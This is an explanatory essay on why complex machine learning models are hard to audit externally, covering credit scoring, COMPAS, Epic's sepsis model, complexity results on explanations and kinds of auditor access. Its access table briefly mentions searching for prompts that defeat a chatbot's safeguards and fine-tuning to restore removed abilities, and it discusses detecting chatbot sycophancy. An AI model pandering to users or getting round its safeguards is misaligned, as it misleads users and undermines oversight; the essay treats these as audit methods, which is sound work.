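# Why complex machine learning models are hard to audit, and why often only their developers understand their features

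## What is an external audit of a machine learning model, and what is a feature?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose settings are learned from data instead of chosen by a programmer. It takes an input, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a paragraph of text, and returns a score, a label or more text. Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use such models to make or prepare decisions about people, who usually cannot see how the models work. One remedy is an external audit, in which people who do not work for the developer examine the model in a structured way and report whether it meets some standard. How much the auditors can learn depends on the model's complexity, on what they are allowed to examine, and on whether anyone, including the developer, understands the model's features, which are the variables and internal patterns it uses to compute its answer.

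### A credit score in two versions

Credit scoring is a useful example because lenders use both very simple and very complex models for the same job. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks used AI to judge creditworthiness by November 2024. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, is still the main way to estimate who will default.

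Take a lender whose simple model uses five variables: missed payments in the past two years, the share of the credit limit in use, income in thousands, the age of the oldest account in years, and the number of recent credit applications. The model multiplies each by a weight and adds everything to a constant (the weights here are fictional):

z = −3 + 0.7 × missed payments + 1.5 × share of limit in use − 0.02 × income − 0.05 × account age + 0.2 × recent applications

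The sum z is the logarithm of the odds of default, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. Someone with two missed payments, 60% of the limit in use, an income of 40,000, an eight-year-old account and one recent application gets z = −1.7, or a 15% chance of default. With no missed payments, the chance would be 4%. An auditor who has the six numbers can check this on paper and tell the applicant that each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, roughly two, whatever else the application contains.

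A training algorithm set those weights, not the lender, and nobody wrote down a reason for the 0.7. Training starts from arbitrary weights and compares the resulting predictions with what past borrowers did. If the model predicts default with probability p, the penalty is −ln p for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid. For a prediction of 4%, that is 0.04 if the borrower repaid and 3.2 if the borrower defaulted, so the penalty is large for confident mistakes. The algorithm then computes the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how the average penalty would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats.

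The lender's complex model uses 300 variables and 500 decision trees. A decision tree applies a branching series of yes-or-no tests to each applicant, such as whether they have missed more than one payment or are using over 70% of their credit limit, and ends in a number. The model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the sum into a probability with the same formula as before. Training builds the trees one after another, each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. If every tree is six tests deep, the model contains up to 31,500 tests and 32,000 final numbers, and it applies 3,000 of the tests to each applicant.

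Each step is simple, but missed payments may appear in hundreds of tests, with different cut-offs and after different earlier tests, so their effect can't be read from a single number like the 0.7 in the simple model. Schwartz and colleagues therefore describe the contribution of an individual variable to such an ensemble as hard to gauge.

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, now offers a simple score of this kind. It ranges from 100 to 999, and consumers can calculate it themselves by adding up their points on twelve criteria. A record free of payment problems earns 264 points. The previous method drew on about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that around 25% of companies have moved from its older industry scores, and it expects about half to have done so by the end of 2026.

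### What an auditor tries to establish

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards. A company's own staff can conduct one, but outsiders give internal audits little credence, partly because companies rarely share the results. Audit firms, regulators, researchers and civil society groups conduct external audits. In the European Union, "notified bodies" also conduct them. These are organisations that member states appoint to check certain high-risk systems.

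Auditing has two parts, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call "verification" and "evaluation". Verification is confirming that a specific claim is true, such as the lender's statement that its model does not receive applicants' ethnicity. Evaluation is measuring or analysing what a system does, such as how often the model turns away people who would have repaid. Brundage and colleagues write about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and they want auditors to examine the whole organisation at these companies, including its security and decision-making. They also grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception, but they do not consider this level feasible yet.

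Two competent audits can contradict each other when no criterion is stated. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported a higher rate of false positives, meaning people rated high-risk who did not go on to reoffend, among Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each racial group. A later check with a fairness-auditing tool supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

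Neither side in that dispute needed to know which variables drove the scores. An auditor could compute error rates by group from predictions and outcomes alone, as easily for the 500 trees as for the five weights. Verma and colleagues therefore treat auditability as separate from explainability, though they think explainability helps with auditing. Complexity is less of an obstacle to measuring how often a model errs, and for whom, than to finding out why it refused a particular applicant or whether it will behave the same way on applicants unlike any in the test. An auditor has to examine the model's features to answer the last two questions.

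### Two senses of "feature", and two ways of knowing one

In a credit model, a feature is an input variable such as income or the number of missed payments. Developers seldom use raw records directly. They combine, rescale and encode them and fill in missing values, which is called feature engineering. Even a simple feature like the share of the credit limit in use is one record divided by another.

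People who study neural networks often use "feature" in another sense. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and transforms the result. The units' values for a given input are called activations. During training, the network learns to represent patterns in these activations that nobody specified, and these are called learned features. For example, a chatbot's input is fragments of text, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that language models internally represent space and time, although no developer supplied variables for them.

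Understanding a feature can mean knowing what it stands for or knowing how much it affects the model's output. Suppose one of the lender's 300 columns is labeled "util_6m_adj". The developer who built it knows that it is the average share of the credit limit in use over six months, with any gap filled by the previous month's value. An outsider can't tell this from the label. But even the developer can't tell from the definition how much the column raised a particular applicant's estimated risk. Either of them would have to work that out from the trees or run experiments on the model.

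People complain both that only the developers understand a model's features and that the developers do not know which features matter. Both complaints can be true of the same model and the same developers, because the first is about what the features mean and the second is about how much they influence the model's output.

Researchers run experiments on a set of American Express credit records that sorts its variables into five categories, such as payment, balance and delinquency, but doesn't disclose what any individual variable is. *Landscape-Dependent Performance of Photonic Quantum Solvers in QUBO Feature Selection* (2026), a study of methods for choosing a good subset of variables, uses 159 of them and notes that the data permit a "partial audit only". Researchers can select and rank these variables by how much they help predict default without knowing what they record.

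Features can also be hard to understand when the model's arithmetic is simple. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who screened reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A linear model computed the score from more than 400 hand-written features, and the researchers showed the screeners how much each feature contributed. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Zytek and colleagues conclude that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They observe that developers mostly want to know how a feature affects the model, while the people who act on the model's output want to know how the feature relates to the world.

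Lenders themselves face the opposite gap, in which they know what a feature means but not how much it influences the model. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), lenders need to be able to identify what drives a model's prediction for one applicant, for particular groups, and overall. They do not learn this just by building the model. Schwartz and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on loans from the US platform Lending Club, ranked its features with an attribution method (one that assigns each feature a share of the credit for an output), and built simpler models on the top ten. These performed about as well with 88.5% fewer features. Nobody could have told from the feature definitions which ten would be enough. The removed features may still have influenced the full model, since a model can use a feature even when another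 could replace it.

No file defines a learned feature, so the developer, like an outside auditor, has to do research to find out what it means and what influence it has.

### Which obstacles a right to audit removes

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces the opacity of machine learning to three sources. The first is secrecy, when companies or states withhold how a system works. The second is that most people lack the technical skill to read code or models. The third is that optimisation over very many variables, at the scale that makes machine learning useful, does not match the way humans reason, even for a specialist with full access to the system.

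A legal or contractual right to audit removes the secrecy for the auditor, though the public may still see only the conclusions. It doesn't give the auditor the necessary skill. Auditors can hire specialists, but some of the relevant expertise is hard to hire. After the evaluator METR tested Anthropic's models, the AI company wrote that most expertise in prompting and fine-tuning language models is within AI companies, in a comment reproduced by Casper and colleagues. The right to audit also doesn't reduce the scale of the computation. An auditor who receives a full copy of the 500 trees has the same 32,000 numbers as the lender and as much difficulty understanding them.

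Disclosure also does not guarantee that the people affected will understand their scores. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) describes complaints from people whose rating dropped under SCHUFA's new score although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. One complainant called the result neither transparent nor justified. People can add up the twelve numbers that make up their score, but they cannot tell from this why each criterion counts as much as it does.

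### Kinds of access

Auditors' access to a system varies widely. Casper and colleagues describe this access with the terms black-, grey- and white-box, taken from software testing, and add "outside-the-box" for information about how developers made and deployed the system.

| Access | What the auditor gets | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Submit one loan application twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the scores |
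| Grey-box | A limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind an output | Use a chatbot's probabilities for each possible next word to steer a search for prompts that defeat its safeguards |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune, meaning to train the model further | Fine-tune on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back |
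| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Learn that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data, and test for the biases one would expect from them |

An intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, lets auditors run any computation on the model but prevents them from copying its parameters.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor with black-box access can pose as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the replies, but this tests only the prompts the auditor thought of. An auditor with white-box access can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not adjust its answers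 to the user's politics.

Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about a model, which is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor who has every threshold in the 500 trees can measure how util_6m_adj affects a score without knowing what the feature means. With only the lender's data dictionary, an auditor could look up the meaning but not measure the effect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also treats model access and information as separate. It adds time as another category, because evaluators need it to design, debug and repeat their tests. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, in-house teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, and independent researchers and civil society groups black-box.

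The argument that complex models are hard to audit, and that often only their developers understand the features, comes down to three claims:

1. **The complexity of a model limits what outsiders can examine.** Beyond some size, even an auditor who holds the entire model cannot establish why it produces the outputs it does. The claim loses much of its force if simple models do the same jobs equally well, or if reliable methods exist for explaining the complex ones.
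2. **Knowledge of the features sits mostly with the developers, and it is incomplete.** They know what the input features mean, which outsiders often do not, but they may not know which of them drive the model's judgments. Learned features are the hard case, since developers may lack both kinds of knowledge.
3. **External auditing is practical only with particular kinds of access, evidence and institutions.** Two opposite findings would count against this: that queries alone tell an auditor enough, or that even full access tells an auditor too little.

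## Does complexity itself make a model's decisions hard to explain?

An auditor who has all 32,000 numbers in the lender's tree ensemble can compute any applicant's score in a fraction of a second. Explaining the score takes more work, because an explanation also covers hypothetical applicants, such as the same person with one fewer missed payment or a higher income. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how hard this is for different kinds of model. It uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

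### Three questions about a decision

They consider models whose inputs and output are all yes or no, and ask three things about a decision. The *smallest change* is the fewest features one would have to flip to reverse the decision. The *smallest sufficient set* is the smallest group of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. *Counting completions* means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest produce a yes.

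A hypothetical lender checks whether an applicant has a clean payment record, a steady income and a guarantor. It approves anyone with a clean record and at least one of the other two, which covers three of the eight possible combinations.

Now suppose the lender refuses an applicant who has none of the three. Changing one feature would not reverse the decision, but adding both a clean record and a steady income would, so the smallest change is two features. The lack of a clean record guarantees a refusal by itself, so the smallest sufficient set contains one feature. For the count, suppose we know only that an applicant has no steady income. The record and the guarantor are unknown, which gives four completions, and the lender approves only the one with both a clean record and a guarantor.

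Checking every case is practical for eight applicants, but each extra feature doubles the number of cases. With 30 features there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs, which a computer checking a million a second would finish in 18 minutes. With 60 features it would need over 36,000 years. Searching for a smallest sufficient set takes even longer, because there are as many candidate sets as inputs and each set has its own completions to check.

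Some models allow shortcuts. The toy lender's rule is also a linear model that gives two points for a clean record, one for a steady income and one for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least three points. Adding features in order of their points, highest first, until the total reaches three gives the smallest change that would get the applicant with no points approved. This takes two steps, and even with 300 features it would only require sorting a list.

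The same rule can also be written as a decision tree that tests the record, then the income, then the guarantor. The shortcut here is to work backwards from the ends of the branches, counting the fewest flips the applicant needs for approval. At the guarantor test, the applicant needs one. At the income test, the applicant still needs one, because flipping the income leads straight to approval and leaving it leads to the guarantor test. At the record test, the applicant needs two. The computer visits each test once, however many applicants the tree could receive.

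Neural networks have no general shortcut, because a network can encode any logical formula. For example, a unit can compute a logical "and" by adding up n inputs that are each 0 or 1, subtracting n − 1, and replacing a negative result with zero. It then outputs 1 only if every input is 1. Barceló and colleagues turn problems known to be hard into questions about networks. One is the vertex cover problem, which is like placing cameras on as few street corners as possible so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A network can take a list of corners with cameras and output yes if they cover every street. If the list starts empty, the smallest change that flips the output is to add the smallest set of corners that covers every street. A fast method for finding smallest changes in every network would therefore also solve the camera problem quickly on every map.

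### How hard each question is

Barceló and colleagues compare neural networks with linear models and with decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin. They also consider an easier version of the second question, which only requires checking whether a proposed set of features guarantees the decision.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
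| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | P | Σ2p-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in P if the work of solving it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, which computers can usually handle. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one, and a quick method for any such problem would give a quick method for all of them. For a coNP-complete problem, evidence for a "no" answer can be checked quickly. One completion that reverses the decision shows that a set isn't sufficient, but there is no known quick way to confirm that no such completion exists.

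Solving a Σ2p-complete problem requires searching through many candidate sets, and even checking a single candidate is hard. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions to an NP problem, and computer scientists believe these are harder still.

The separation depends on the assumption that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists expect this to be true. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026) described the question as open in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, days after OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs about a related mathematical problem. They add that a proof that P and NP are equal wouldn't necessarily provide a method fast enough to use.

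Two entries in the table show that trees and linear models can be hard to explain, contrary to the usual view. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for decision diagrams, even for ordinary decision trees. Anyone can list the features tested on an applicant's path down a tree, but a much shorter list might also guarantee the result, and finding the shortest can require searching through combinations of features. Counting completions is #P-complete for linear models, because it includes the problem of counting how many selections of objects stay under a weight limit.

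Both problems have easier versions that a computer can solve quickly. For a decision tree, it can find a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, though a smaller set may exist. For a linear model, it can approximate the count as closely as one likes. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no such fast approximation exists for neural networks. Using a finer measure of difficulty and another unproven assumption, they also find that the smallest change is harder to compute for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six.

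### Many small models, and unrealistic applicants

The lender's 500 boosted trees form an ensemble, not a single tree or a neural network. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to ensembles, which combine the votes of many smaller models. Finding the smallest change is in P for a single tree but NP-complete for an ensemble. Checking a sufficient set likewise goes from P to coNP-complete, and counting from P to #P-complete. Keeping every tree very small doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from combining them.

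Combining just two linear models is enough to make the smallest change hard to find. One model can test whether a sum is at least some target, and the other whether it is at most the target. Together they test whether the sum equals the target, and deciding whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to exactly a given amount is a classic NP-complete problem. For trees, by contrast, most of the questions can be answered in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, by a method whose work grows roughly like m^k for k trees with m end points each. The lender's trees have 64 end points each, so three of them would give about 262,000 combinations, and all 500 would give a number with more than 900 digits. Bassan and colleagues conclude that someone who wants explanations should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

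Their results also cover Shapley values, a popular way of dividing the credit for an output among the features by averaging what each feature adds to every possible combination of the others. Computing them for an ensemble's final yes-or-no decision is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as the counting problems above. The total score is easier to explain because its Shapley values are the sums of the Shapley values for the individual trees, which can be computed in polynomial time, at least if the features are treated as independent. So the lender can compute Shapley values for the total score, tree by tree, and still have no quick way to compute them for the approval.

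All these questions cover every possible input, including unrealistic ones. A set of features may fail to guarantee a refusal only because the model would approve an imaginary applicant with six missed payments and no credit history. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) examines what happens if an explanation has to hold only for realistic inputs. Its example is a decision tree that tells images of a 0 from images of a 1. Some pixels may be enough to determine the tree's answer for real images of those digits, but not if the remaining pixels can be part of a picture of a cat.

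Excluding unrealistic inputs requires a second model that recognises realistic ones, which can be harder than the original task. If the second model is a neural network, explaining the simple model becomes as hard as explaining the network. For both decision diagrams and linear models, finding the smallest change to an input that alters the decision then goes from P to NP-complete, and finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even with a linear detector, finding the smallest change is NP-complete for a linear model. The difficulty doesn't increase when both models are decision diagrams. A simple model is therefore easy to explain only if realistic inputs are also easy to describe.

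### What the hardness results imply for an audit

These are worst-case results about whole classes of models. If P and NP differ, no fast method works for every neural network or every large ensemble, but a particular lender's model may be much easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues list several lines of work in which researchers translate tree ensembles into logical formulas or optimisation problems and give them to general-purpose solvers. Such solvers can be quick in practice on problems that are hard in theory, though nobody can guarantee their speed in advance.

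An auditor may also not need an exact answer. Anyone can run the model on 10,000 random completions and estimate the share it approves to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however large the model is. Barceló and colleagues rule out a different kind of approximation for networks, one that has to be accurate relative to the true number. The difference matters for rare failures. If one completion in a billion triggers a disastrous output, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include none of them, and the estimate will be zero.

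The results also don't measure human understanding, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A computer can easily explain a linear model with 400 obscurely worded features, but social workers who used one found it confusing.

The results apply to developers as much as to auditors, because Barceló and colleagues assume that whoever asks the question already has the complete model. Complexity can therefore explain why nobody has a good account of a decision, but not why a developer would have one that outsiders lack.

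### The case for not building complex models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for using simple models for important decisions, because complex ones are so hard to explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to the common practice of training a complex model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model matches the first 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. Even if their outputs match closely, the two models may use different features. For example, the second model could use race to reproduce a reoffending score that the original calculates only from age and criminal history, because these correlate with race.

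Her main example of an alternative is a list of three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS derived from data from Broward County, Florida. This is the complete model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
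4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list's rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial score, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can answer the earlier questions about the list by reading it. For a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, age and sex guarantee the prediction, and either being 21 or being a woman would reverse it. People can then debate whether the justice system should treat a man and a woman with the same record differently, without first needing an audit to find out that the list does. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

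The rule list matched a model that was secret but not necessarily complicated, which limits what the comparison shows about complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging from its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. A competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model by her own group, which sums a separate contribution from each part, won a prize.

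Rudin also gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and if this group of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She expects this mainly for structured data with meaningful variables, such as credit files and criminal records. Her argument makes a good simple model likely, but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset.

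Someone still has to find the simple model, which can be a hard computational problem of its own. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The number of possible lists is enormous, and CORELS needs mathematical shortcuts to avoid trying them all. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. In effect, the developer does the hard computation once, during training, and spares everyone who later wants an explanation. That suits an auditor well, but it gives the developer a cost and no obvious reward. Rudin adds that a company would struggle to charge for each use of a three-line model that anyone can copy.

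She proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### The case for auditing complex models instead

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that requiring full transparency can leave everyone worse off. They model a regulator and a lender who want somewhat different things. The regulator can take in only a short summary of the lender's model, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. It can either require models simple enough for the summary to capture completely, or allow any model whose summary has the coefficients it wants and leave the rest to the lender.

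Suppose both care about the same population but prefer different predictions. Let f be the most accurate prediction and g the one the regulator would like best. Write R(h) for the average squared error that remains when a linear formula in a few variables approximates h as well as it can. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better by allowing complex models and checking the summary exactly when

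R(f − g) < R(g)

Auditing is a better policy than simplicity when the two sides' disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal model. For example, a home-equity credit line may be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession, so a regulator who worries about recessions wants the model to treat it differently. If that is the only dispute, one variable is enough to summarise it, while the full relationship between a credit file and default may need hundreds. Simplicity is better when the two sides disagree widely, or in ways too intricate to summarise.

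The choice of summary also matters. Many explanation tools pick the variables that account for most of a model's behaviour, but Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator should pick the ones that best capture the disagreement. For example, a company may worry that a hiring model discriminates by sex. If the model penalises gaps in a CV and women have more of them, a summary based on whether applicants have a degree won't reveal the problem, even if degrees account for most of the scores.

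The test used about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. The complex model was an ensemble of boosted trees, and the simple model was a linear regression on five variables. Each summary also used five variables. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The approval gap below is how much more often the lender approved non-minority applicants than minority applicants.

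| The lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted summary, the gap almost disappears and the model still predicts better than the simple one. Blattner later worked with FinRegLab to test explanation tools for credit models. *Trust but Verify* (Gilson, 2022) reports that Blattner was surprised that the more complex models were both more accurate and more equal across demographic groups.

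In a second test, the regulator cared about how the model would perform in a recession. The targeted summary reduced the error in a bad economy from 0.178 to 0.156 but raised it in a good one from 0.093 to 0.125. Under the lender's own weighting of good and bad times, these figures average to an error of 0.131, compared with 0.123 for the simple model the lender would choose. The regulator therefore gains but the lender does not, although Blattner and colleagues describe the gains as shared by both sides.

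This doesn't refute Rudin, because a linear regression on five variables is much cruder than the additive models and optimised scorecards she recommends, and a better interpretable model might have closed much of the gap in accuracy. The targeted audit also requires the regulator to know in advance what it disagrees with the lender about, and to have the data to measure it. For the fairness test, that data was an estimate of each borrower's ethnicity from their name and address. A regulator worried about discrimination by ethnicity could choose variables that miss discrimination by age.

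Still, the targeted audit avoids the hard problems from earlier in this section. A regulator only has to estimate the model's average behaviour over real borrowers from a sample of scores, not account exactly for one decision across all possible inputs. A rejected applicant therefore learns nothing about their own case from the audit.

### How much accuracy do simple models cost?

The dispute depends partly on how much accuracy a lender or court loses by using an interpretable model. Recent evidence suggests that for tabular data the loss is often small, though not always zero. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks, in which ensembles were more accurate than interpretable models, but only by a limited margin. It also describes a study of real policy settings that found no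 direct trade-off. That study also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable, which counts against Rudin's side.

Newer designs may narrow the gap further. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network meant to be interpretable, which matched boosted trees on two datasets and did slightly worse on another. The network's designers ran these tests themselves, and on one dataset plain logistic regression did equally well. The credit models that Schwartz and colleagues built from ten features also suggest that the gap can be small, since they performed about as well as the full ensemble.

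*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It didn't include black-box models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable one. It did find an "interpretability tax" in computing time, since methods that search for very compact models take significantly longer to train. For tasks with a yes-or-no answer, it found no stable ranking of the methods and no reliable way to predict from a dataset's characteristics which would do best. A developer who gets a poor result from one interpretable method has therefore learned little about how the others would perform.

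That makes Rudin's weaker proposal more demanding than it sounds, because a company could report the accuracy of a half-hearted attempt at an interpretable model. An auditor would need to know which methods the company tried and how thoroughly, or would need the data to try some independently. This is feasible for a credit or reoffending score, and a lender that keeps its 500 trees for a tiny gain in accuracy has chosen a model that is hard to explain.

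Complex models for images and text are harder to replace with simple ones. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird, and are about as accurate as the networks they came from. But these classifiers still rely mostly on an ordinary deep network to judge which parts resemble which examples. None of these studies offers a replacement for a chatbot that is anywhere near as simple as three rules.

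## What can an outsider learn by querying a model?

Black-box access is enough to measure how often a model gives a particular answer. The number of queries this takes depends on how precise the measurement has to be and how rare the answer is.

### How many queries a measurement takes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender approves men more often than women. The difference between the two approval rates is called the demographic parity gap. The auditor draws n men and n women at random from the lender's applicants, submits their data and compares the shares approved. A sample can differ from the population by chance, and a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a large difference is. If p is a group's true approval rate and p̂ is the rate in a random sample of n of its members, then

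P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Estimating each rate to within 0.025 is enough to estimate the gap to within 0.05, or five percentage points. For 95% confidence in the result, the probability of an error larger than 0.025 must be at most 0.025 for each of the two estimates. Setting 2e^(−2n × 0.025²) equal to 0.025 gives n = ln 80 / 0.00125, or about 3,500 people per group.

That number is conservative because the inequality holds for any model and any approval rate. The approximation that pollsters use gives about 770 per group. With either method, knowing the gap to within one percentage point takes 25 times as many queries, because t is squared.

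Rare failures are much harder to find. If one input in 10,000 triggers a failure, the chance that n random queries all miss it is 0.9999^n, so an outsider needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding it. The 7,000 queries that measured the approval gap would have had about a 50% chance of finding it at least once. A chatbot with this failure rate that answers a million messages a day would fail about 100 times a day.

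These calculations assume that the auditor's inputs resemble real ones, the auditor knows who belongs to which group, and the answers come from the model the developer actually uses.

### Scores and outcomes: the Epic sepsis model

To find out how often a model is right, an auditor must compare its predictions with what happened afterwards, which hospitals often know. Epic, an electronic health records company, sells US hospitals a proprietary model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, from 2018, was a form of logistic regression, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

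Outside researchers then compared its scores with what happened to patients. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random scores would get about 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version, so in at least one test it did slightly worse than chance.

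Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, an ensemble of boosted trees that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

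Epic's own tests at three sites had given the new version an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the outside check found no sign that this was inflated. It also showed that the model varies between hospitals, since the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another's alarm setting.

The results also depend on what counts as a correct alarm and which cases are included. When Wong and colleagues required sepsis to follow within four hours of a prediction, staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 alarms to find one case. On Epic's advice, the researchers also ignored the new version's first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the site.

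The switch from a regression to a tree ensemble did not make the model harder to check, but the scores and outcomes were less useful for explaining why the first version performed badly. Wong and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including that version's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the doctor would learn little from a high score. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

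### What outputs alone could not settle about COMPAS

In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica compared error rates and also ran a regression. From the regression, it concluded that Black defendants received higher scores than other defendants of the same sex with similar criminal histories, which is a claim about what influences the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the regression treated age incorrectly.

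The developer's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and several subscales, such as history of violence, that come from a questionnaire with 137 variables. Only the two ages can lower the score. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has no points on any subscale. For these people, the score depends on age alone, so if the documentation is right, their scores should decrease linearly with age.

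In data from Broward County, COMPAS scores fall with age along a curve that flattens out. Rudin and colleagues estimate that ten more years lower the general score by 0.56 for a 20-year-old but by only 0.21 for a 60-year-old. A regression that assumes a straight line gets some of these effects wrong, so if one racial group is younger on average, it can attribute to race a difference that is due to age. After subtracting the age curve, the researchers found that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race".

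That is weaker than a finding that it doesn't, because they had none of the 12 questionnaire items behind the work and education subscale and none of the 10 behind the substance abuse subscale. One question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and the answer could carry information about race. They call their age curve a conjecture and note that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm it.

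*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) goes too far in describing ProPublica's findings as "not validated". The difference in false positives can be counted directly, and a later check reproduced it. ProPublica's conclusion about race and the score is in doubt, however. Rudin and colleagues point out that a model based only on age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so unequal error rates do not show that the scores depend on race.

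Both groups worked from a fixed set of real defendants' scores. An auditor who could query COMPAS could settle the question about age with 63 queries. The auditor would submit the same questionnaire for every age from 18 to 80, holding the age at first arrest constant, and plot the resulting scores.
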